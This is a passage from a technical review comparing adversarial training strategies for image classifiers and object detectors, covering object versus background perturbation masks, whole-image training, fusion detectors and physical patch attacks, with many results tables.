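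Whole-image training did much better against those attacks, but its loss of 2.3 is about the same as the loss (ln 10) of a classifier that gives each of the ten classes equal probability. The attack was very strong, with a perturbation budget of 0.3 of the brightness range, nearly ten times the usual one for CIFAR-10.

These results differ from Wang and colleagues' in an important way. Training on the stronger, whole-image attack also helped against the milder background attack, reducing the loss from 2.96 to 0.52. It was still less effective than training on the background attack itself, as the theory of ideal training predicts.

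The background attack was mild partly because CIFAR-10 classifiers depend more on the object than on the background. Even with this large budget, the attack reduced one classifier's accuracy only from 95.2% to 59.3%. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) likewise found that objects were far more vulnerable to perturbation than backgrounds on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

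The invented linear example matches only some of the CIFAR-10 results. In the example, background-only training produces a classifier that ignores the background features and weights the object features equally. Whole-input training produces the same classifier, apart from a scale factor that doesn't affect its decisions, so the two methods are equally accurate on clean data and under any attack. The example correctly predicts that background-only training makes background attacks harmless, but on CIFAR-10 the two methods produced very different classifiers. A likely reason is that real objects also contain many weak features, which only whole-image training discourages a network from using.

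On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, background-only training did protect against whole-image attacks, reducing the loss from 68.2 to 0.55, not far from the 0.27 from whole-image training. This may be because the digits are white on black, so a network can resist attacks by treating every nearly black pixel as black, a simple rule with no equivalent for photographs. Mądry and colleagues found filters that roughly apply this rule in an adversarially trained digit classifier, as Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?* A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so a filter learned at the edge of the image also protects the middle.

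Random noise on the background can reduce reliance on it too. Singla and colleagues added noise outside the object in about half of the training batches. Accuracy on images with noisy backgrounds rose from 52.0% to 59.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 74.4% to 73.7%. The gain is uncertain because the results varied by about six points between runs. When they also added a penalty for sensitivity to the background, accuracy with noisy backgrounds reached 63.9%, and clean accuracy was 75.0%. They note that adversarial perturbations could replace the noise, but they didn't test this.

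Researchers are still trying to reduce models' reliance on the background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses altered backgrounds to do this. But *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) reports that suppressing all of a classifier's background features goes too far, because some of them support the right answer.

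### Separate budgets for object and background

A defender doesn't have to choose between perturbing a region fully and leaving it alone. Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples*, gave the object and the background separate budgets. Vorobeychik, one of the authors of the fusion comparison, also worked on this study. The attack solves

max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y), with ‖δ ⊙ m‖ ≤ ε_F and ‖δ ⊙ (1 − m)‖ ≤ ε_B

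where m is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. Setting ε_B to zero confines the attack to the object, and setting ε_F to zero confines it to the background. Each PGD step updates the two parts of the perturbation separately, scales each back to its own budget if necessary, and adds them together.

The researchers allowed larger changes to the background than to the object because people attend less to it. In their main experiment, they used photographs from ten ImageNet classes and set an ℓ2 limit of 2 on changes to the object and 20 on changes to the background. They compared this training with ordinary adversarial training on the whole image, with a limit of 2.

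Under an attack with both budgets, the ordinary adversarially trained classifier was right less than 10% of the time. Training with both budgets raised accuracy by up to 40 points and lowered accuracy on clean images only slightly. Against ordinary whole-image attacks with a budget above 3, the classifier trained with both budgets was up to about 20 points more accurate than the ordinary adversarially trained one. The test set had only 100 images, so a single image changes accuracy by a full point, but differences of 20 or 40 points are probably real.

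The two-budget attack is stronger than the ordinary attack with a budget of 2, because it can make all the same changes and many more. Training with this stronger attack made the classifiers more robust, whereas Wang and colleagues' early-fusion detector became less robust when trained with a stronger attack. The classifiers started from networks pretrained on ImageNet, while the detectors' Waymo training started from random weights. This may partly explain the different results, since there is evidence that the detectors underfitted.

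Tong and colleagues also mapped which pixels most affected each classifier's loss. The maps for two-budget training had sharper object edges and less activity in the background. They conclude that this classifier depended less on the background, as the linear model would predict when the background budget is large. However, the maps are only a few examples, and Moayeri, Pope and colleagues found that another kind of heatmap looked similar on average for models that differed greatly in their sensitivity to background noise. Swapping the backgrounds would have been a better test.

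### Removing the background

Vaishnavi and colleagues removed the background altogether. They blacked out everything except the object in both training and test images, and allowed the attacker to change only the object. They used small crops from COCO in ten classes and photographs of German road signs, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. These are the accuracies in per cent:

| Input | Training | COCO, clean | COCO, attacked | Signs, clean | Signs, attacked |
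|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | Ordinary | 79.5 | 2.3 | 98.0 | 18.7 |
| Object only | Ordinary | 81.6 | 3.0 | 98.0 | 38.4 |
| Whole image | Adversarial | 61.5 | 30.8 | 89.5 | 55.3 |
| Object only | Adversarial | 72.9 | 53.6 | 91.2 | 64.6 |

On COCO, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 18 points with the background and by 9 points without it. Roughly half of the drop therefore seems to come from the perturbed background. This fits the most consistent result in Wang and colleagues' study, that box-only training gives better clean scores than whole-input training. The two cases differ, though, because a box-trained detector still receives the background and can use it.

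The gain under attack is harder to interpret because removing the background deprives the classifier of distracting information and the attacker of pixels to change. Vaishnavi and colleagues cite a theory in which the perturbation a network can withstand is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of inputs. Objects filled about 56% of their COCO crops, so by this rule removing the rest would let the network withstand perturbations about a third larger, even if the background had never misled it.

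An experiment by Borji partly separates the two effects. He trained classifiers, without adversarial training, on whole COCO images, on crops of the bounding boxes, and on objects cut out and placed on a dark background. Their clean accuracies were 66.9%, 78.0% and 80.3%, respectively. The classifier trained on cut-out objects was also the most robust to FGSM and PGD. Its robustness rose further when Borji deleted the part of the perturbation that fell on the dark background. The classifier was the same, so this gain came entirely from restricting the attack.

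Both studies assume that the defender knows exactly where the object is. Vaishnavi and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper bound on what such masks can achieve. In practice, another network would have to find the object first, and an attacker could target that network instead. Box-only training avoids this problem because it needs the boxes only during training.

### From classifiers to detectors

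A detector needs the background, whereas a classifier can do without it. The detector has to identify most of an image as containing no object, and it needs the pixels just outside a car to locate the car's edges. Whole-image perturbations interfere with both tasks. The oversized boxes that Wang and colleagues observed have no equivalent in classifiers.

Objects also take up much less of a driving scene than of a classification image. If an object fills 56% of an image, extending an ℓ∞ attack from the object to the whole image multiplies the perturbation's ℓ2 norm by about 1.3. If the boxes cover 5% of the image, it multiplies the norm by about 4.5. The choice of mask therefore affects attack strength far more in detection, and classifier experiments may understate the damage from perturbing the whole image.

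Models may also depend more on the background when objects are small. For *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) selected 15 ImageNet classes with strong spurious cues. The objects were smaller and less central than those in RIVAL10, and classifiers relied far more on spurious features. A detector looking for distant pedestrians may likewise lose a lot of accuracy if training teaches it to ignore the street around them.

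However, the background of a driving scene is a weaker clue to an object's class. Water strongly suggests that an image shows a ship, but cars, pedestrians and cyclists all appear on the same streets. The street is more useful for judging where an object might be and how large it should look.

Bounding boxes are also less precise than the outlines used in most of the classifier studies. In Borji's COCO images, the object filled only about 58% of its box. Box-only training might therefore reduce a detector's reliance on the road beside a car's wheels but not on the road farther away.

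One could test this directly by training one detector with each mask and then changing only the backgrounds, for example by pasting the same cars into different streets or adding noise outside the boxes. If the linear model applies to detectors, the detector trained on boxes should lose a larger share of its clean mAP than the one trained on whole images. It would then also be more vulnerable to attacks placed beside objects.

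## Does whole-image training also fail on camera-only detectors?

Whole-image training usually helps camera-only detectors withstand strong attacks. In studies published between 2019 and 2026, undefended detectors scored close to zero under such attacks, while adversarially trained ones typically scored between 10 and 50 mAP out of 100. But the trained detectors' scores on clean images fell sharply, in one case by 60%, which is more than the 45% that early fusion lost on Waymo.

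A large drop in clean score is therefore not unique to fusion. The fusion study differs in how well its undefended detector held up under attack. The studies of 2D detectors below all perturb the whole image. Unless stated otherwise, scores are mAP from 0 to 100, and a box counts as correct if its IoU with the true box is above 0.5.

### Attacking the class or the position of an object

An attacker can try to raise a detector's classification loss, its localisation loss or their sum. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) found that changing a pixel to raise one loss often lowers the other. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the classification loss by 3 units and lowers the localisation loss by 4. An attack on the sum will darken the pixel, which raises the sum by 1 but makes the object easier to classify.

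Their training method keeps the two losses apart while it looks for a perturbation:

1. Start from a random perturbation within the budget.
2. Take one FGSM step that increases the classification loss.
3. Go back to the same starting point and take one step that increases the localisation loss.
4. Keep whichever of the two images has the higher total loss, and update the network on it.

They trained SSD from random weights on about 16,000 photographs from Pascal VOC, with a budget of ε = 8:

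| Loss attacked in training | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| Classification | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 |
| Localisation | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 |
| Sum of the two | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 |
| Whichever does more damage | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 |

Every adversarially trained detector was far more robust than the undefended one. The last version also resisted two published attacks that it had not been trained on, scoring 28.5 and 44.9, compared with 0.3 and 6.6 for the undefended detector. On COCO, the same method lowered SSD's score on clean images from 39.8 to 27.8 but raised its score under one of those attacks from 2.8 to 16.5.

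Training on the sum is the most direct way to apply ordinary adversarial training to a detector. SSD lost 46% of its clean score when trained this way, almost the same share as early fusion lost on Waymo, though SSD was trained with four times the budget.

The SSD detector trained on localisation attacks is the closest match to the fusion study, in which Wang and colleagues also attacked the localisation loss, trained with a single step from a random perturbation, and started their Waymo detectors from random weights. Whole-image training worked on SSD even with these choices.

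The trained detectors don't seem to have suffered catastrophic overfitting, which single-step training can cause. Their scores stayed fairly stable as Zhang and Wang increased the number of attack steps. Li, Chen and Hu later objected that tests of this kind used steps as large as the whole perturbation budget, which makes PGD weaker. They trained SSD with the same method and attacked it with smaller steps. It scored 19.6 under a classification attack and 38.1 under a localisation attack, compared with 1.3 and 5.3 for the undefended detector. The training did make the detector more robust, but the original tests had overstated its robustness to classification attacks.

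### Balancing the attack over objects and classes

An attack on a detector's total loss can leave some objects correctly detected, because one object or one common class contributes most of the loss. Chen, Kung and Chen (2021), in *Class-Aware Robust Adversarial Training for Object Detection*, tried to make the attack more even. They cap the classification and localisation losses of each object, average them within each class, and then average over the classes:

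L = (1/C) Σ_c (1/n_c) Σ_j [ℓ_cls(j) + ℓ_loc(j)]

C is the number of classes in the image, and n_c is the number of the detector's candidate boxes that match objects of class c. If nine of ten matching boxes contain people and one contains a dog, the dog's weight rises from a tenth to a half, the same as all the people together. The attacker uses this loss only to compute the perturbation, and the network still trains on the ordinary detection loss.

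They adversarially fine-tuned SSD detectors that had already had normal training, again with ε = 8. They also re-implemented Zhang and Wang's method for comparison:

| Dataset and training | Clean | FGSM, classification | FGSM, localisation | Ten-step PGD, classification | Ten-step PGD, localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, undefended | 75.2 | 16.2 | 25.0 | 1.2 | 4.3 |
| VOC, class-balanced | 51.3 | 32.5 | 43.3 | 22.4 | 36.7 |
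| COCO, undefended | 45.1 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| COCO, Zhang and Wang's method | 19.0 | 12.7 | 14.6 | 11.0 | 13.5 |
| COCO, class-balanced | 23.7 | 16.8 | 18.9 | 14.2 | 15.5 |

On COCO, the detector trained with Zhang and Wang's method was slightly worse than the undefended one under both FGSM attacks. A version that capped the losses but didn't balance them over objects or classes was also worse under both, and its clean score fell by 60%, to 18.2. On VOC, an undefended SSD with a different feature extractor beat its class-balanced counterpart under the FGSM localisation attack, by 42.0 to 40.1. Whole-image training can therefore make a camera-only detector less robust than an undefended one, but in this study it did so only under weak attacks and by small margins.

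Training on COCO with Zhang and Wang's method lowered clean mAP by 26.1 points. The FGSM classification attack lowered the undefended detector's mAP by 31.8 points and the trained detector's by 6.3. That difference of 25.5 points was slightly smaller than the loss in clean mAP, so the trained detector scored lower under this attack than the undefended one. Ten-step PGD lowered the undefended detector's mAP by 42.1 points and the trained detector's by 8.0. The difference was then 34.1 points, more than the loss in clean mAP, so the trained detector scored higher.

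Balancing the classes may matter less than the COCO results suggest. When Li, Chen and Hu compared the methods on VOC, a Faster R-CNN scored 19.1 under a classification attack after class-balanced training, 19.0 after training on the plain detection loss, and 18.2 after training with Zhang and Wang's method. The undefended detector scored 0.1, so all three methods helped by nearly the same amount.

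### Starting from a robust backbone

The starting weights make a much larger difference. Most detectors have a backbone, a network that turns pixels into features for the rest of the detector to use. Engineers usually train it first to classify ImageNet photographs. Li, Chen and Hu instead start from a backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet. They then adversarially train the whole detector, but update the backbone at a tenth of the normal learning rate so that it keeps its robustness.

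To save time, the training uses the "free" adversarial method, which repeats each batch of images four times. On each repeat, a single backward pass gives the gradients for updating both the weights and the perturbation. The two are updated together, and the perturbation carries over to the next repeat. This takes about as long as normal training. Training with ten-step PGD took about ten times as long, and its detector scored 32.4 under a classification attack, compared with 32.2 for the faster method.

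The effect of the starting weights is clearest for Faster R-CNN on VOC with ε = 8. The three middle rows use the same optimiser and learning rate:

| Starting weights of the backbone | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended detector, for comparison | 80.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Normal training on ImageNet | 44.6 | 15.7 | 34.6 |
| Normal training as part of a VOC detector | 58.5 | 19.0 | 40.3 |
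| Adversarial training on ImageNet | 64.7 | 29.0 | 49.0 |
| Adversarial training on ImageNet, full recipe | 69.7 | 32.2 | 51.8 |

On VOC, changing only the starting weights reduced the loss of clean mAP from 45% to 20%, and the full recipe reduced it to 13%. This makes it more likely that the starting weights explain much of why whole-image training harmed early fusion less on KITTI than on Waymo.

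Li, Chen and Hu's results also cast doubt on one argument against underfitting, that Wang and colleagues gained no extra robustness by training longer. Li, Chen and Hu too found that robustness levelled off when they trained ten times as long from a normally trained backbone, but a robust backbone gave far better results in the original training time. A plateau may therefore mean that the detector started from poor weights, rather than that it had learned all it could.

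The recipe also worked on COCO, with ε = 4 and three quite different detectors. FCOS is a one-stage detector, and DN-DETR is a transformer. Each cell gives the clean score and then the score under a classification attack:

| Detector | Undefended | Adversarial training, normal backbone | Adversarial training, robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 / 0.1 | 41.2 / 18.6 | 49.3 / 25.5 |
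| FCOS | 60.9 / 1.4 | 35.6 / 17.7 | 46.6 / 25.2 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 / 0.2 | 44.8 / 18.4 | 49.1 / 27.7 |

With robust backbones, the three detectors have similar scores under attack, so the design of the rest of the detector seems to matter less than the backbone. Replacing Faster R-CNN's ResNet-50 backbone with the newer ConvNeXt-T raised its clean score to 55.4 and its attacked score to 32.4.

The published defence that collapsed when Li, Chen and Hu used smaller PGD steps also scored 0.7 to 1.3 lower than the undefended model under a classification attack. It trains some parts of SSD on clean images and others on perturbed ones, and uses an extra network to distinguish them. That network recognised only large perturbations, so this looks like a failure of the mechanism rather than of whole-image training in general.

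### A benchmark of attacks and training sets

Defences that work against PGD may not work against attacks of a different kind. Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, compared four digital attacks, all of which can change any pixel:

- OSFD distorts the features inside the network and causes errors of every kind.
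- EBAD and CAA make the detector give objects the wrong class.
- PhantomSponges adds the same perturbation to every image and produces false detections.

They tested seven COCO-trained detectors on photographs from VOC. Besides mAP, they scored localisation and classification separately, which shows how each attack affects the two tasks. The EBAD attack, for example, lowered YOLOv3's classification score by 51% but its localisation score by only about 20%.

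The benchmark also shows that ε is a poor measure of how visible an attack is. OSFD changed no value by more than 7 brightness steps, but its perturbations were more visible than those of EBAD, which had a limit of 10, according to a measure designed to match human perception. Euclidean length tracked visibility better than the largest single change. This is a further reason to compare box and whole-image perturbations at equal Euclidean length as well as at equal ε.

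#### Transfer to transformer detectors

OSFD perturbations computed on YOLOv3 lowered mAP by 84–93% on six of the seven detectors, including YOLOv3 itself. The seventh, a recent transformer detector called DINO, lost 27%. The other three attacks lowered DINO's mAP by less than 5%. Winter and colleagues conclude that current attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors.

That conclusion is too broad, because DETR is also a transformer detector and lost about 90% under OSFD. The backbone may be a better explanation. DETR has the same ResNet-50 backbone as Faster R-CNN, while DINO has a Swin transformer. The attack that lowered DINO's mAP the most, by 40%, came from a Mask R-CNN that also has a Swin backbone. Li, Chen and Hu also found that perturbations transfer more easily between detectors with the same kind of backbone.

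Poor transfer does not mean that a transformer detector can do without a defence, because the benchmark included no attacks computed on DINO itself. When Li, Chen and Hu attacked an undefended DN-DETR directly, its score fell from 61.9 to 0.2.

#### Mixing attacks in training

Winter and colleagues then fine-tuned YOLOv3 on VOC images altered by one or more of the attacks. The table shows some of the results, with CAA at a strength of 30 and EBAD at 50:

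| Fine-tuned on | Clean | CAA | EBAD | OSFD | PhantomSponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| CAA | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| PhantomSponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

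Training on a mixture of OSFD and EBAD gave the best all-round protection. Training on EBAD, OSFD or PhantomSponges alone worked better against that attack, but each left a larger weakness elsewhere. The mixture's lowest score in the table is 64.8, compared with 53.5 for OSFD alone, the highest low from training on a single attack. Faster R-CNN showed the same pattern, with lows of 62.1 for the mixture and 51.5 for OSFD.

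Replacing some of the attacked training images with clean ones lowered the score under attack much more than it raised the clean score. When only a quarter of the training images contained CAA perturbations, the clean score rose by 2 points, but the score under OSFD fell from 53.0 to 23.0.

These scores under attack are much higher than those in the earlier studies, but they come from an easier test. The attacks take between 17 and 84 seconds per image, and the training images seem to have been fixed in advance, not recomputed as the network learned. The test images also seem to have been made to fool the original detector rather than the fine-tuned one. The detector trained on OSFD scored 73.9 on images from a weaker version of CAA and 73.5 on clean images, which would be very unlikely if the attack had been computed against that detector. The benchmark is good evidence for varying the attacks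 in training, but it doesn't show how these detectors would perform against an attacker who knows their new weights.

### Camera-based 3D detectors

Some driving systems estimate 3D boxes from cameras alone, often by converting several views into a map seen from above. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Camera-based 3D Object Detection* (2023) found that models that scored better on standard datasets were not necessarily more robust, so a detector's score on clean images is a poor guide to whether it needs a defence.

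Adversarial training has helped camera-only models against camouflage, a pattern that covers an object's surface. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (2026) describes fine-tuning on 500 camouflaged samples whose camera arrangements differed from those in the test set. This substantially restored the performance of every model tested, to 0.615 for BEVFormer-base and 0.567 for CVT. However, the camouflage covers only objects, so the experiment is closer to box-only than to whole-image training. It also used the same kind of attack in training and testing.

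### What could explain the opposite result in the fusion study?

The studies differ from the fusion study in several ways at once:

| Study | Sensors | Starting weights | Attack in training | Budget (ε) | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Camera and LiDAR | Random (Waymo) | One step | 2 | Driving scenes |
| Zhang and Wang | Camera | Random | One step | 8 | Everyday photographs |
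| Chen and colleagues | Camera | Normally trained detector | Ten steps or four repeats | 8 | Everyday photographs |
| Li, Chen and Hu | Camera | Robust backbone | Four repeats | 8 or 4 | Everyday photographs |

Neither random starting weights nor single-step training can be the whole explanation, since Zhang and Wang used both and still made SSD much more robust. A budget of 2 isn't too large in general either, because SSD learned from perturbations four times as strong. A Faster R-CNN did too with images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, so the result doesn't depend on small images.

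The second sensor is the most likely cause of the reversal. Wang and colleagues' camera-only detector became more robust after whole-image training with the same data, budget and schedule as the fusion detectors. When an attacker perturbs only the camera image, an undefended fusion detector still has clean LiDAR data and may keep much of its score, but an undefended camera-only detector has no other input. With ε = 2, Zhang and Wang's undefended SSD dropped from about 72 to about 4, or 6% of its clean score.

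Whole-image training cut early fusion's clean score on Waymo to 55% of its original value, so an undefended model that kept more than 55% of its clean score under attack would almost certainly beat the trained one. Undefended camera-only detectors keep far less than that under strong attacks, so training can halve their clean score and still improve their score under attack. When the attack is weak enough, an undefended camera-only detector also beats a trained one, as the FGSM results on COCO show.

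This doesn't explain why early fusion lost so much clean performance with a budget of only 2. Random starting weights probably contributed. Driving scenes may also be harder, because they contain many small, distant objects. When Li, Chen and Hu trained Faster R-CNN on COCO from a normal backbone, average precision on clean images fell by 46% for small objects and 39% for large ones. For DN-DETR, the losses were 45% and 28%.

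Waymo's stricter IoU threshold for vehicles could have added to the loss. On COCO, the same Faster R-CNN kept 66% of its clean score at a threshold of 0.5 and 58% at 0.75. Adversarial training therefore seems to make camera-only detectors' boxes somewhat less precise too, but the difference is too small to explain the fusion result by itself.

The second sensor can't fully explain the failure, because late fusion did become more robust to whole-image attacks on Waymo. A useful experiment would be to start the fusion detectors from robust weights. Late fusion could use a robust ImageNet backbone unchanged for its camera branch, but early fusion would need a new first layer because it takes five channels instead of three. In both cases, pre-training could bias the detector towards the camera, as Wang and colleagues feared.

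These 2D camera-only studies show that whole-image training can be much better than no defence, but none of them compares it with box-only training. The fusion study did compare the two on a camera-only detector, and box-only training gave the higher clean score on KITTI. Li, Chen and Hu's recipe would allow a stronger comparison, and the only change needed would be a mask that limits the perturbation to the boxes during fine-tuning. But the backbone would already have had whole-image adversarial training on ImageNet, which might give the box-trained detector some robustness to background attacks.

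## Which training region holds up against physical attacks?

Physical attacks make large changes to a small part of a scene, whereas both masks in the fusion study spread changes of two brightness steps over a larger area. Training on small, strong patches can protect much better against printed patterns on objects. The best results for person detectors come from combining such patches with a faint perturbation of the whole image. However, some attacks place a pattern next to the object or fill the background with false boxes, and training only inside object boxes does not prepare a detector for either.

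Most of the studies below paste the pattern into the image digitally, which is probably a harder test for the defence than a printed pattern.

### One strong rectangle

In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested whether whole-image training protects image classifiers against three physical attacks: a pattern on the frames of a person's glasses, stickers on a stop sign, and a square patch anywhere in the image. One classifier recognised the faces of ten people and another recognised 16 kinds of American traffic sign.

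Their alternative to whole-image training uses one rectangle per image:

1. Slide a grey rectangle across the image and find the position where it raises the loss most.
2. Run PGD inside the rectangle at that position, with a budget of half the brightness range.
3. Train the classifier to give the right answer on the result.

The rectangle covered about 5% of a traffic-sign image and 10% of a face image. Testing every position is slow, so a faster version uses the gradient to pick 10 or 30 promising positions and tests only those.

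On stop signs with stickers, training with the rectangle worked far better than training on the whole image. The table gives accuracy in per cent, using the best settings for each defence. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common answer.

| Training | All signs, clean | Stop signs, clean | Stop signs, strongest sticker attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.7 | 100 | 25 |
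| Whole image | 97.0 | 97.5 | 42.5 |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.2 | 100 | 62.5 |
| Rectangle, every position | 92.5 | 100 | 90.5 |
| Rectangle, faster version | 95.8 | 100 | 84 |

The test had only 40 stop signs, so each one counts for 2.5 points, but the gap between 42.5% and 90.5% is much too large to be chance. Rectangle training did lower clean accuracy across all signs by six points. No version of whole-image training stayed above 40% against the patterned glasses once the attack was strong.

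The square patch on faces produced a pattern much like the one in the fusion study:

| Share of the image covered | Undefended | Whole image | Rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 94.2 | 99.3 |
| 5% | 80.7 | 48.3 | 98.7 |
| 10% | 41.2 | 34.4 | 97.8 |
| 15% | 19.4 | 28.9 | 97.2 |
| 20% | 9.8 | 23.5 | 81.2 |
| 25% | 5.8 | 19.0 | 24.2 |

Whole-image training made the face classifier less accurate than an undefended one against small patches, but more accurate against large ones. It lowered accuracy by only 5 points on clean faces but by 32 points under the smallest patch, so a lower clean score can't explain the weakness against small patches. Underfitting is also unlikely, because when Wu and colleagues attacked whole face images with PGD at ε = 8, a classifier trained this way was right 73.6% of the time and the undefended one was never right. The classifier had learned to resist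 faint changes across the whole image, but this did not carry over to a strong change in one place. On traffic signs it did carry over to some extent, and whole-image training gave higher accuracy than no defence against patches of every size.

Rectangle training, by contrast, is weak against whole-image attacks. On faces at ε = 2, it lowered accuracy from 44.0% to 39.8%. On traffic signs at ε = 8, it raised accuracy from 24.7% to as much as 46.9%, while whole-image training reached 86.8%. Wu and colleagues call rectangle training largely unhelpful against whole-image attacks, which is too harsh for the traffic-sign results.

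The rectangle can go anywhere in the image, so it isn't a box mask, but in a cropped photograph of a face or a sign, most positions are on the object. A street scene contains many objects, and searching for the worst position on each of them would make training very slow.

### A patch in each box and a faint perturbation everywhere

Li and colleagues designed PBCAT to avoid that search. For each training image, the method does the following:

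1. Choose about half of the labelled boxes, so that the detector also learns from objects without patches.
2. Place a square at random in each chosen box, usually near the centre. Its side is 0.28 times the diagonal of the box.
3. Divide the square into 64 smaller squares and measure how strongly the loss responds to changes in each one.
4. Keep the 32 with the strongest response, and let their values change by up to 64 brightness steps.
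5. Add a perturbation of up to 4 brightness steps to every pixel of the image.
6. Train the detector on the result.

For a car whose box is 250 by 100 pixels, the square is 76 pixels wide and covers 23% of the box. After step 4, the strong perturbation covers about 12%.

PBCAT uses the robust backbone and "free" training method from Li, Chen and Hu's recipe, so each step needs only one backward pass, however many objects the image contains. Training a Faster R-CNN on eight GPUs took 44 hours with PBCAT and 34 hours with whole-image training.

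#### Comparison with whole-image training

Li and colleagues trained on COCO and tested the detectors on people. One attack puts a square patch on the person. The other two cover the person's clothes, one with a repeating texture and one with a camouflage pattern. The attacker knew the defended network in every case. These are the average precision scores for Faster R-CNN, from 0 to 100:

| Training | Clean | Patch | Texture | Camouflage |
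|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Whole image, Zhang and Wang's method | 92.3 | 54.6 | 1.4 | 34.5 |
| Whole image, Li, Chen and Hu's recipe | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The clean and patch scores come from photographs, and the clothing scores from computer-generated people in 130 real scenes. Ten defences of other kinds, most of which filter or mask suspicious parts of the image, scored at most 6.0 against either clothing pattern.

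Whole-image training helped this detector against all three attacks, even though no physical attacker could make the changes used in training. It was much less reliable with other detectors. With FCOS, it lowered the score under the patch attack from 53.9 to 29.9, while PBCAT raised the score slightly, to 58.0. With the transformer DN-DETR, whole-image training raised the score under the patch attack from 2.4 to 23.5 but left the scores under both clothing attacks at or near zero.

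FCOS, a camera-only detector, was much less robust after whole-image training than with no defence. In the digital tests on camera-only detectors, whole-image training did worse than no defence only under weak attacks, and by small margins. The FCOS comparison does not include clean scores for these photographs, so some of the drop may come from lower accuracy in general.

#### What each part contributes

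Li and colleagues also trained Faster R-CNN with parts of the method removed. The second row repeats their whole-image baseline for comparison:

| Training | Patch | Texture | Camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Whole image only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Plain square patch only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Plain square patch and whole image | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Selected parts of the patch and whole image | 77.6 | 63.3 | 56.4 |

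Training on patches alone didn't help, even against a patch. This is the closest test of confining a strong perturbation to the object's box, and its result contrasts with Wu and colleagues' success with rectangles. The results may differ because Wu and colleagues searched for the patch's position, whereas Li and colleagues chose it at random. Li and colleagues' patches also had half the budget, and detecting a person is a different task from recognising a face.

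Adding the faint whole-image perturbation raised the score under the patch attack from 35.4 to 72.8. But combining a plain square with a whole-image perturbation gave lower scores against both clothing patterns than the whole-image perturbation alone. Only selecting sensitive parts reversed this. When Li and colleagues kept a random half of the small squares instead, the scores fell to 59.0, 14.2 and 47.0. The position of the perturbation within an object therefore seems to matter a great deal, and a plain box mask leaves that position to the attack algorithm.

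The broad ranking of the texture scores is more reliable than any single difference between them. The full method scores 63.3 in this comparison and 60.2 in the main one, and small design changes can move the score by 30 points or more.

Training with larger patches made the detector less robust, even against patterns that cover a whole outfit. In a version with 16 parts per patch, doubling the patch's side length lowered the score from 78.3 to 63.4 under the patch attack and from 50.8 to 24.6 under the texture attack. Li and colleagues suspect that a large, strong patch destroys too much of the object for the detector to learn from. Clarysse and colleagues found a similar failure when data was scarce. A faint perturbation covers the same area as a large patch but leaves the object recognisable.

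These results weaken the case for leaving the background unperturbed. PBCAT does badly without its whole-image perturbation, which has twice the budget of the fusion study's camera training. The robust backbone probably makes that larger budget easier to learn from. Li and colleagues didn't try a faint perturbation confined to the boxes, so the benefit could come from the faint changes on the person rather than those in the background.

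### When the attack moves to another object

A defender can't know which object an attacker will choose. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *AdROD*, adversarially trained a small YOLO detector on patches on stop signs, then tested it on patterns on other objects. They also tested their own defence, AdROD, which uses no adversarial training. The table shows the attacks' success rates in per cent, so lower is better. An attack succeeds if the detector misses the object, misclassifies it or places its box badly.

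| Target | Patterns tested | Undefended | Trained on stop-sign patches | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 4 | 38–85 | 9–19 | 15–22 |
| Traffic light | 2 | 44–73 | 23–48 | 10–20 |
| Car | 2 | 87–91 | 50–61 | 25–29 |
| Person | 2 | 59–69 | 65–68 | 9–17 |

Training on stop signs protected stop signs very well, traffic lights and cars partially, and people hardly at all. One of the two attack patterns on people succeeded more often after the training than before. Clean mAP fell only from 0.562 to 0.539, so the training did little general damage.

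Wu, Guo and colleagues got a similar result outdoors when they drove towards a real stop sign with a printed patch on it. The patch had no effect on the undefended detector from more than 12 metres away, but between 8 and 4 metres the detector failed in every frame. The detector trained on stop-sign patches did about as well as AdROD, whose continuous version failed in 2.5% of frames on average. A detector trained on patches on people did much worse.

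The results also depend on the kind of pattern. The team covered the whole sign with a semi-transparent pattern, which alters more of the object than a solid patch does, but less strongly. At opacities up to 30%, AdROD beat the detector trained on solid stop-sign patches. At higher opacities, every detector performed poorly.

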